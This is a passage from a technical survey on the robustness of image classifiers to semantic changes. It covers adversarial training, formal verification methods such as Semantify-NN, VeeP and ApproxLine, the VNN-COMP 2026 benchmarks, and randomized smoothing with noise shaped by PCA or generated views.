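An edit is only a fair test if the situation in the requirement still holds. If the editing model removes the vehicle ahead, for example, the car is free to accelerate. Automatic checks found that the situation survived in 93.4% of images on average, and in 71.4% when the edit changed the density of trees, the worst case. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples from the worst cases and concluded that the checks were too strict. If the checks were right, and all of the remaining 6.6% of images were counted as failures, they would make up about 40% of the failures reported. Independent reviewers would give stronger evidence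 than the researchers' own inspection.

A written instruction can describe changes that no principal component captures, such as replacing a sedan with a truck, but it does not specify an amount. "Different lighting" has no smallest step and no limit, so testers cannot use it to find the point where a network begins to fail. Two editing models may also produce different changes from the same instruction.

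### Whether training on pixel attacks helps

Training against pixel attacks gives little protection against semantic changes and can make a network less robust to them. Shapira and colleagues trained their ResNet with and without the pixel part of StyleAT. The table shows the percentage of genuine LFW pairs that each version accepted under attack.

| Attack | No defense | Latent edits only | Latent edits and pixel changes |
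|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| DiffPrivate, largest budget | 33.8 | 38.0 | 47.2 |

The pixel part made a difference of about one point or less against BoundStyle at every budget, so nearly all of that gain came from training on latent edits. It supplied about two thirds of the gain against DiffPrivate, but DiffPrivate's images contain pixel noise, so this part of the improvement is not evidence that the network became more robust to semantic changes.

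An existing defense that trains on adversarial patches, without any latent edits, gave similar results. It raised the ResNet's result against DiffPrivate from 41.7% to 54.6% at the second-largest budget, but lowered it against BoundStyle at β = 3 from 39.5% to 35.4%. Shapira and colleagues treat this defense as a stand-in for pixel training. The comparison is loose because a patch changes a small area strongly, while a norm ball allows small changes everywhere.

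Dunn and colleagues found that networks trained against pixel attacks were less robust than ordinary ones to coarse changes, such as changes in shape or location. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, training against pixel attacks helped against a latent attack, but only by about five points.

The Latent Transfer Attack also fooled adversarially trained networks more often than its competitors, with success rates of 57.6% to 74.4% depending on the network used to make the images. Six competing attacks all scored between 40.9% and 46.6%, although their success against undefended networks varied widely. The similar scores suggest that the defended networks already misclassified many of the original images before any attack. If so, both sets of figures overstate what the attacks achieved, and the difference between them is more informative than either set alone.

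## Proving robustness over a range of feature values

Failed attacks along a feature direction do not rule out a successful one. Suppose an experimenter tests a rotated image at a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the classifier is right every time. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that it could still fail at some angle between 30 and 30.00009 degrees. Testing every value proves robustness only if the feature has finitely many values. For example, a small image can be shifted by whole pixels, or partly covered with a square, in a limited number of ways. Mohapatra and colleagues tried them all, which took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

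Brightness, hue and the step t along a principal component can take any value in a range, so certifying robustness to them requires a mathematical proof. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, which holds with certainty, unlike statistical guarantees based on random noise. However, most verifiers were designed for L_infinity balls and perform poorly on feature neighborhoods unless the problem is adapted.

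### Why a box around the path fails

A verifier starts with a range of values for every pixel. From these it computes a range for every number in the network's first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the label cannot change. Otherwise the verifier has no proof, although the classifier may still be robust, because the computed ranges are often wider than the true ones.

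The simplest way to apply this to a feature is to give the verifier the smallest box around the path, which ignores the fact that the pixels move together. Take a linear classifier of four pixels with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and move the image along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. A step t changes every pixel by t/2, so the score changes by

t/2 − t/2 + t/2 − t/2 = 0

The label therefore never changes, however long the step (ignoring clipping). The box for steps of up to t in either direction lets each pixel change by up to t/2 independently of the others. The verifier has to allow for raising pixels 1 and 3 while lowering pixels 2 and 4, which changes the score by 4 × t/2 = 2t. If the label changes when the score falls by 3, using the box proves robustness only for steps shorter than 1.5.

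For weights w and direction v, the true change is t|w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …|, while the box bound is t(|w₁v₁| + |w₂v₂| + …). The gap grows with the number of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with weights of equal size and random sign, the box bound for uniform brightening would typically be about 55 (√3,072) times too large.

### The feature as an extra layer

The remedy is to put the feature map in front of the network as an additional first layer. The enlarged network takes t as its input, and the new layer turns t into the image x + t v. The verifier now starts from a single range, the one for t. In the four-pixel example, the new layer and the classifier combine into

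w·(x + t v) = w·x + (w·v) t = w·x + 0 × t

and the verifier finds that the score is constant.

For a principal component, this layer is exactly linear, with the entries of vₖ as its weights and x as its constant term. Clipping a pixel value p to the range from 0 to 1 adds two bends, and the clipped value equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 1). A ReLU, the most common nonlinear part of a neural network, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

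Other features need more bends. Mohapatra and colleagues measure hue as a position h on the color wheel, from 0 to 6. As h increases, the amount of red stays at its maximum until 1, falls to its minimum at 2, stays there until 4, and is back at its maximum from 5 onward. Four ReLUs describe this:

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

Rotation is much harder because each pixel in the original image affects a given position in the rotated image only within a narrow range of angles, but may affect it strongly within that range.

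Mohapatra and colleagues compared their method, Semantify-NN, with two conversions to pixel ranges, one with the same budget for every pixel and one with a separate budget for each. The table gives the average change up to which each method could prove robustness for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found an error.

| Feature | Same pixel budget | Separate pixel budgets | Feature layer | Feature layer and splitting | Error found |
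|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

Across all the networks and these three features, the feature layer alone made the provable range 40 to 110 times as wide as a single pixel budget did. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as two to three orders of magnitude, which is more than its table supports. With splitting, the proofs came close to the true limit. For hue, that limit lies between 1.794 and 1.964 on average, and the certified 1.794 is a turn of about 108 degrees on the color wheel. For a larger, fully connected network, the bounds were further apart, at 0.974 and 1.456. All of these networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered images correctly.

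### Splitting the range

Splitting the range means proving the label separately for each part. This helps because verifiers of this kind replace every bend in the network with straight-line bounds. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The tightest straight line above its output rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, this line gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. If we split the range at 1, the error is at most 0.5 in the left part and zero in the right part, where the ReLU has no bend. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so shorter ranges can give much tighter bounds on the scores.

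Curved paths need splitting for a second reason. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if such a verifier succeeds for a set of images in one pass, it has also proved the label for every weighted average of those images. This adds no requirement for a principal component, because averages of images on a segment lie on the same segment. But the average of two rotations of a digit shows two faint, overlapping digits, and such averages may belong to another class. If they do, a single pass can't cover a wide range of angles.

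Without splitting the range of angles into parts, Semantify-NN proved robustness to rotations of only 0.008 degrees for the CIFAR-10 network in the table. Proving each part separately would have required around 40,000 parts. The researchers saved time by computing the range of every neuron for each part, merging those ranges, and using one set of straight-line bounds for many parts. This raised the average proven rotation to 10.65 degrees, though the grid search found no errors before 30.81 degrees on average. For MNIST, the proofs reached 43 to 46 degrees, and the first errors appeared at 46 to 51 degrees.

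It is not obvious how large the parts should be. Equal parts have to be small enough for the hardest stretch of the range, and are then wastefully small elsewhere. Branch and bound tries the whole range first and splits it after every failure, so it spends much of its time on parts that are too large. VeeP, the method of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, predicts the next step from the previous ones. After each attempt it records how long the verifier took and the lead, which is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of any other. It then fits two curves for a next step of length δ:

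speed = a δ e^(−bδ)

lead = c + d e^(gδ)

Speed, the length proved per unit of time, is low for very short steps because they prove little, and for long steps because they slow the verifier. It is highest at δ = 1/b, so VeeP takes a step of that length if the predicted lead is positive there. Otherwise, it takes the longest step for which the predicted lead is positive. For one ImageNet photograph, it began with brightness steps of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then chose 0.0028. If a step fails, VeeP tries a shorter one, down to 0.00001. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove every step.

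On average, VeeP proved 96% of the maximal provable range in 29 minutes, while existing splitting methods proved 73% in 58 minutes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen estimated this maximum by using a grid search to find the nearest error. The table shows the share of the range that each method proved and its average time in minutes.

| Network and feature | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
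| CIFAR-10, small ResNet, brightness | 100% in 8 | 100% in 32 | 89% in 61 |
| Same network, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 | 49% in 145 | 30% in 164 |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet, hue | 78% in 41 | 25% in 67 | 37% in 68 |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet, lightness | 93% in 65 | 17% in 83 | 52% in 71 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet, brightness | 92% in 130 | 6% in 180 | not tested |

Most runs used one GPU for up to 90 minutes, but those in the second and last rows used eight GPUs for up to three hours. With no time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and only 1.2 times slower than an ideal method given the best step in advance.

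The proven ranges extend far outside the usual norm balls. For the small ResNet, the nearest error caused by changing brightness was 0.42 away on average, more than 13 times the L_infinity budget of 8/255. An earlier version of the paper also covered PCA features.

Adding a second feature makes the proof take much more computation, as the second row shows. If one feature needs 100 steps, two may need 100 × 100 small squares, and ten would need 10²⁰ pieces. VeeP's software handles at most two features, so it cannot verify a neighborhood with a separate limit for each of ten principal components.

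### Exact proofs and PCA slices

A ReLU network's robustness along a single principal component can be determined exactly. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) describes ExactLine, a method Sotoudeh and Thakur developed for line segments. It follows the segment through the network, layer by layer, and marks every value of t at which a ReLU switches between zero and a positive output. The network is linear between neighboring marks, so the correct class's lead over any other class is smallest at one of the two marks. Checking that the correct class leads at the endpoints and at every mark therefore proves robustness over the whole segment, which testing a million evenly spaced values would not do.

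With several components, the network's linear pieces are regions instead of intervals, and their number can grow exponentially. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) studied how far exact analysis can go on MNIST. A typed affine decision structure (TADS) is similar to a decision tree and computes exactly the same function as the network. Each branching point tests a linear inequality, and each path ends in a label. To check a set of images, one keeps only the paths that some image in the set can follow. If these paths all end in the same label, the classifier is robust on the set. If not, they describe every error in it.

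A norm ball in 784 dimensions produces far too many paths for all but very small networks. Nolte and colleagues therefore restrict the L_infinity ball to a slice containing only the images that the first few principal components can reach. Any error in the slice is also an error in the ball, but a proof for the slice does not cover the rest of the ball. For example, the four-pixel classifier above never changes its score along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, but a step of one unit along (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 changes the score by 2.

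They solve this by changing the classifier. If a network receives only an image's scores on the first k components, as in the defense that Carlini and Wagner tested, changes perpendicular to those components have no effect. It only remains to bound how far the scores can move. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the score on component v changes by at most

ε(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₇₈₄|) ≤ ε√784 = 28ε

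where v₁ to v₇₈₄ are here the entries of v. A proof for all score changes of up to 28ε therefore covers the whole ball in pixel space. For the first six MNIST components, the factor was about 20 instead of 28, so a proof for score changes of up to 0.3 gives a pixel budget of 0.015. This is a twentieth of the usual MNIST budget. The requirement is also stricter than necessary, since an attacker usually can't push every score to its limit at once. The set of allowed scores is again a box that contains impossible combinations.

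Keeping few PCA components lowers accuracy, but keeping more quickly makes the analysis larger. A network that used two components classified 46% of the test digits correctly, and the TADS around one image had 51 nodes. With six components, accuracy rose to 74%, but the TADS around another image had about 4,600 nodes. The same design reached 91% without PCA, and reaching 90% with PCA took roughly a tenth of the 784 dimensions. These networks had only five layers of ten neurons each.

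Training on PCA scores makes robustness easier to prove, but it does not necessarily make a network more robust. In the two-component example, the TADS revealed an image of a 9 that looked almost identical to the original, but the classifier labeled it 5. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's results for convolutional networks.

### Proofs through a decoder

A decoder can take the place of the feature layer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) connects the output of a generative model to the input of a classifier to form a single network that turns a latent code into a label. *Generate and Verify* (2020) criticizes an earlier approach of this kind for sampling finitely many images from codes without meaning. It constructs a meaningful space of codes, then uses a verifier to cover the infinitely many images that the decoder produces from that space. The decoder's images are only 16 by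 16 pixels.

Mirman and colleagues extended this to 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image and considered all codes on the line between the two. The decoder maps these codes to images of a head turning from one side to the other. A second network detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", none of which should change as the head turns. The decoder and detector together have nearly 100,000 neurons.

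Verifiers based on straight-line bounds are useless here, because one pass has to cover the average of the first and last image, a blend of two faces looking in different directions. ExactLine avoids this problem, but a good decoder bends the line into so many pieces that the computation often ran out of memory. Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, is a compromise:

1. Follow the line exactly through one layer, splitting it wherever a neuron switches.
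2. Where many short pieces lie close together, replace them with one box that contains them all.
3. Repeat this for each layer of the decoder and the detector, and check every remaining piece and box at the end.

The boxes allow some impossible combinations of values, but only over short stretches of the path. Even for the worst of four decoders, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. In another test, which added a mustache to a face, it proved this for 30 attributes.

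ApproxLine also tracks the fraction of the line that each piece and box represents, so a partial failure still gives bounds on the share of the line where the classifier's answer is unchanged. The detector's answer for "no beard" was unchanged on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path to the mustache. Random sampling can also estimate this share, but its error bounds hold only with high probability.

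Each of these two results concerns a single photograph, and the proofs apply only to images that the decoder generates. If the decoder blurs faces in the middle of a turn, for example, the proof covers those blurred images and not sharp photographs of a turning face. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the guarantee in its own proofs through generative models depends on the quality of the network that defines the allowed changes.

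### The scale of proofs in 2026

Decoder proofs have since become a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which a verifier earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. Three of the 2026 benchmarks join a generative model to a second network:

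| Images | What varies | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road with a vehicle ahead | Distance to the vehicle, four latent numbers | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 17 minutes |
| View from a taxiing aircraft | Position, heading, two latent numbers | 203,000 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Slanted handwritten digits | Latent code for the slant | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 | 5 minutes |

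In the road benchmark, the second network uses the picture to estimate the distance, and the verifier must prove that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Some of these networks are vision transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. But the inputs vary only within small ranges, so the number of parameters is weak evidence of how large a change of scene a proof would cover. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, both described above.

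The networks in the competition's benchmarks for pixel changes vary even more in size. One has 138 million parameters, and its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. The vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the budget is only 1/255. Another benchmark uses networks that researchers trained to make proofs easier. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the better of two such networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49%. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove robustness within 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the test images for one network.

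Chains of networks remain difficult to verify, even with specialized tools. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, analyzed systems in which an encoder compresses data for transmission, a decoder reconstructs the data, and a third network uses the result to perform a task. An attacker adds noise to the transmitted code. Their verifier proved robustness for 44% of 600 properties and found about as many vulnerabilities as attack methods did.

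The box method is also still used. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for indoor robots in which a camera moves forward or turns slightly. Images are projected from a detailed 3D model, and the verifier receives the range between each pixel's lowest and highest values. A typical range of motion is 0.00001 meters or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera would move in practice.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. One benchmark includes hidden counterexamples that PGD rarely finds, to expose verifiers that wrongly report a property as proven. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run the network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a tiny amount, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another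 received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require inputs to obey the limits exactly, but different software may still assign different labels to an input very close to the decision boundary.

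## Statistical guarantees from noise shaped by the data

Most verifiers analyze a network layer by layer, which becomes very hard for large networks. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority label. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the image can change before the label might change. The method works with networks of any size, but its certificates have a small, known chance of being wrong.

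### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They certify an image x as follows:

1. Classify a few noisy copies of x and note the most common label, A.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Use this count to calculate a lower bound p on the true share of A, the share that infinitely many copies would give. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
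4. If p is above one half, return A with a certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2.

Suppose n = 100 and α = 0.001. The method abstains unless the classifier labels at least 66 copies as A. With 90 copies labeled as A, p is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.76σ. Even with all 100 labeled as A, p is only 0.933, because the true share could still be below 100%. The radius therefore cannot exceed 1.5σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which raises the limit to about 3.8σ.

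The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the majority label, and not to the network itself. If the network often mislabels noisy images, the majority is small or wrong, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly and had a correct, certified label for 49% at an L_2 radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

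### Why equal noise gives a sphere

When x moves by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and more of them may fall where the network gives another label. The votes around x do not show where those regions are, so the proof has to assume the worst arrangement. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with label A on the side where x starts. After the move, the share of A is

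Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This falls to one half when ‖δ‖ = σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is when x reaches the boundary. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the distance to the boundary is the same for every direction of δ, and the certified set is an L_2 ball. Cohen and colleagues also prove that one cannot certify any larger set containing this ball from the votes alone.

If the noise is stronger in some directions, the worst-case boundary is farther away in those directions. In the four-pixel example, the data have a standard deviation of 4 along the light direction and 1 along the pattern direction. With noise at half those levels, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies steps of up to 3 along light and 0.75 along pattern. The certified set is an ellipsoid. Whitening makes the noise equal in every direction, so the theorem for the sphere applies, and undoing the whitening stretches the sphere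 into the ellipsoid.

### Ellipsoids aligned with pixels, and projections

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, proved the ellipsoid result for any Gaussian noise, but to save computation they used independent noise with a separate level for each pixel value. Each axis of their ellipsoids therefore corresponds to a single pixel value, so none can align with a lighting change, which alters many pixels together. For each image, the method chooses the noise levels that maximize the volume of the certified set. It measures volume by a "proxy radius", which is the certified radius in whitened coordinates times the geometric mean of the noise levels.

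They consider one certified set superior to another only if it contains the other. An ellipsoid can have a larger volume than a ball but fail to contain it because one axis is too short, so it may not protect against every change that the ball covers.

PCA can also shape the certified set through projection. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) projects images onto a PCA subspace and applies randomized smoothing there. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper observed that this raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones, probably because the projection discards useful detail. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* also smooths after a projection. Because the projection removes any change perpendicular to the subspace, the certified set is unlimited in those directions.

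### Noise from 500 neighbors

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues, does the reverse. It adds noise only within a PCA subspace, so its certificate covers no movement outside it. The method computes local components from the 500 training images nearest to x, then follows these steps:

1. For each component j, draw a random number with standard deviation σ√λⱼ, where λⱼ is the component's eigenvalue.
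2. Move x along every component by its random number, and classify the result.
3. Repeat this 100 times and calculate r = σ Φ⁻¹(p) from the votes.
4. Return an ellipsoid around x that extends r√λⱼ along component j.

Here σ is a fraction of the natural variation among the neighbors, not a pixel distance. At σ = 0.5, the noise along each component is half as strong as that variation.

The main test used a ResNet-18 network that predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling. Niazi and colleagues ran the certification on 100 test images, using 30 noisy copies of each to choose the label and 100 to certify it, with α = 0.001. At σ = 0.5, the classifier smoothed with data-shaped noise gave a correct, certified label for 92% of the images, the same as the network's ordinary accuracy. With equal noise at the same σ, the figure was 45%. The gap remained large with test sets of up to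 1,000 images.

Under strong equal noise, the classifier labeled every image "not smiling", which was correct for 45 of the 100 people. Its predictions were certifiably stable because they no longer depended on the image, so the 45% does not represent partial robustness.

### How much the shape of the noise matters

The same σ gives very different amounts of noise under the two methods. Each photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and equal noise changes all of them independently. At σ = 0.5, equal noise has a typical L_2 length of 194, compared with about 30 for the manifold noise.

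Niazi and colleagues therefore added two comparisons with noise of the same average squared length as the manifold noise. One spread the noise equally over all pixel values, and the other over the retained components. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| σ | Equal noise, original size | Equal noise, matched size | Equal noise within the subspace, matched size | Manifold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
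| 0.02 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, reducing the size of the noise accounts for 35 of the 46 points between the first and last columns. Restricting the noise to the subspace adds nine points, and scaling it to each component's spread adds two. At σ = 1, the restriction accounts for most of the gain. The scaling adds one to five points at every level from 0.4 upward. With 100 images, one point is one image, so this benefit is small, though consistent.

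The comparison also puts equal noise at a disadvantage because Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the network, as they wanted to isolate the effect of the noise's shape. An ordinary network is not trained on grainy images. Manifold noise looks more like a change to the face, which is closer to the training data. Using a network trained on noise, Cohen and colleagues still classified 57% of ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.5, among 1,000 classes. A smile classifier trained the same way would probably have scored much higher than 45%.

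### How far the certificate reaches

An image counts toward certified accuracy if its label is correct and its radius is above zero, however small, so the 92% does not mean that 92% of the images withstand changes of a particular size. With 100 noisy copies, the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 0.75 of a local standard deviation, and the average was 0.678. Doubling σ to 1 raised the limit to 1.5 but the average only to 1.157, and certified accuracy fell to about 86%.

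This budget covers all 500 components together, and real faces differ in many components at once. In whitened coordinates, each of the 500 neighbors is exactly 499/√500, or about 22.3, from their average. If x moved by the difference between one neighbor and that average, the certificate would cover at most the first 3% of the path.

The noise is also much larger than the certified changes. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is about 11 units from x in whitened coordinates, around 15 times the maximum radius. Niazi and colleagues show noisy faces with different mouths, eyes, skin tones and hair, but these are examples of the inputs that the network classifies for the vote, not of the range over which its label is certified. Cohen and colleagues point out that the noise in ordinary randomized smoothing is also much larger than the certified changes.

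Some of this noise may also change the correct answer. The network's task is to detect smiles, and Niazi and colleagues list "altered smiles" and opened or closed mouths among the noise's visible effects. The local components come from neighbors that may include both smiling and unsmiling people, so a certificate along such a component could require the network to keep its answer even after the noise has removed the smile. The small certified radius makes this less likely, but nobody labeled the altered faces to check.

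The certificate still reaches much farther along the retained components than a usable certificate from equal noise. Equal noise at σ = 0.02 reached 93% certified accuracy, with an average radius of 0.029 in pixel distance. The volumes that Niazi and colleagues report imply that the local standard deviations have a geometric mean of about 1.3. At the average radius for σ = 0.5, the ellipsoid therefore extends about 0.9 in a typical retained direction, about 30 times as far. However, it provides no protection in about 150,000 other directions. Neither certified set contains the other, so neither certificate is superior by the criterion of Eiras and colleagues.

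### Noise that changes with the input

The certificate guarantees that x and any image z in its ellipsoid get the same label, provided the classifier uses the noise for x in both cases. A deployed system that receives z has no access to x, so it would find the neighbors of z and draw noise from their covariance. Niazi and colleagues explicitly keep the covariance fixed at x. Their proof is valid for that classifier, but it does not cover a system that estimates the noise anew for each input.

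Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that this problem can be serious even when only the overall noise level changes. If the level at z is too far below the level at x, the votes at x cannot certify the label at z, however close the two images are. The table gives the smallest ratio of the level at z to the level at x at which a certificate is still possible.

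| Image size | If the share of A is 90% | If the share of A is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The limits are this strict because the length of the noise hardly varies in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, it typically varies by only 1.3% between noisy copies. If two noise levels differ by 5%, the lengths of their samples rarely overlap. A network could predict A for the longer noise and something else for the shorter noise, and the votes at x would not reveal this. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but a proof that relies only on votes has to allow for it.

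Niazi and colleagues use about 500 dimensions, and 100 copies can establish a share of at most 93.3%. With these values, Súkeník and colleagues' condition rules out a certificate if the noise at z is more than about 7% weaker overall.

Changing the direction of the noise is worse for the guarantee than changing its overall level. The theorems cover only changes in level, but the same reasoning extends to a full covariance matrix. If z has different neighbors from x, its neighbors' components will usually span a different subspace. Noise from one subspace almost never falls in the other, so a worst-case network could always distinguish the two kinds of noise, and the votes at x would prove nothing about z. If both images have the same 500 neighbors, their noise is identical and the guarantee carries over.

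Súkeník and colleagues consider the certificates in *ANCER* invalid because that method also optimizes the noise separately for each input. Eiras and colleagues build on a solution in which the system remembers earlier inputs and the noise it used for them. Súkeník and colleagues describe a similar scheme that divides the input space into regions with constant noise and keeps each certified set within one region. This makes the proof valid, but the system's answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker could exploit that order, and restarting the system could change its answers.

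Another solution, used by Súkeník and colleagues, is to let the noise level change only very slowly from one input to another and to include that limit in the proof. They based the level on an input's average distance to its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this certified larger radii than constant noise when the base noise level was low, but generally did worse when it was high. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly.

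Using one global covariance matrix for every input would also avoid the problem, because the noise would have the same shape everywhere and the standard proof would apply to the deployed classifier. However, global components describe the variation around any one image less accurately, and they include differences between classes.

### Other tasks and the limits of nearest neighbors

Niazi and colleagues also tested the method on a higher-resolution face dataset and three other tasks. The table shows their results at σ = 0.5, in percent.

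| Task | Measure | Without noise | Equal noise | Manifold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile prediction, CelebA-HQ | Certified accuracy | 94.3 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| Labeling each pixel of a face | Certified pixel accuracy | 95.3 | 26.9 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet classification from concept scores | Certified accuracy | 78.6 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| Finding the caption for a photograph | Correct caption ranked first | 41.3 | 0.02 | 35.1 |

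The noise sizes are not matched in these tests, so the gaps again exaggerate the benefit of the noise's shape. In one ImageNet example at σ = 1, equal noise moved the concept scores more than 17 times as far as manifold noise did. The caption results measure accuracy under noise and are not certificates.

The ImageNet test adds noise to scores for concepts such as "mountain peak" rather than to pixels. Another network extracts these scores from the image. Nearest neighbors are a less reliable guide for raw natural photographs than for aligned faces, and Niazi and colleagues say that further research is needed to make the noise follow an object when it moves within the frame. Certification also becomes harder with more classes, because the votes may be split so that no label gets more than half.

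The neighbors limit what the certificate can cover, even with aligned faces. In another experiment, Niazi and colleagues trained the smile classifier on people without a given attribute, such as eyeglasses, and certified it on people who had it. The neighbors also lacked the attribute. Many images still received correct certificates, but certified accuracy fell, most clearly for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the "no beard" attribute. Components computed from people without glasses can alter a face with glasses, but they do not describe how glasses vary.

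### Radar images from other viewpoints

A generative model can supply the random variation instead of PCA. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from the echoes that a moving platform receives. A vehicle can look very different from another angle, but changing the viewpoint should preserve its label.

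Their method generates images of the vehicle from random viewing angles and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. They tested it on 500 images of ten types of ground vehicle. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attack | No defense | Equal noise, σ = 0.002 | Equal noise, σ = 0.02 | One generated view | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 20.00 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
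| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 20.36 | 82.90 | 95.45 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.55 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| Three simulated radar reflectors on the target | 30.51 | 27.64 | 16.18 | 75.27 | 85.63 |

A single generated view restores most of the accuracy that PGD removes, so much of the benefit comes from redrawing the image rather than from voting. Accuracy with ten views is almost the same under the weaker and stronger PGD attacks, which often happens when an attack targets only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the generator could look for changes that survive the redrawing, as Carlini and Wagner did with PCA defenses.

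The procedure returns a label but no certified radius. The formula of Cohen and colleagues requires knowing exactly how the distribution of noisy copies changes when the input changes. When noise is added to the input, changing the input by δ shifts the whole distribution by δ. But if a generator produces the views, a small change to the input can alter all of them in a complicated way, so a certificate would also need a bound on how much the generator's output can change.
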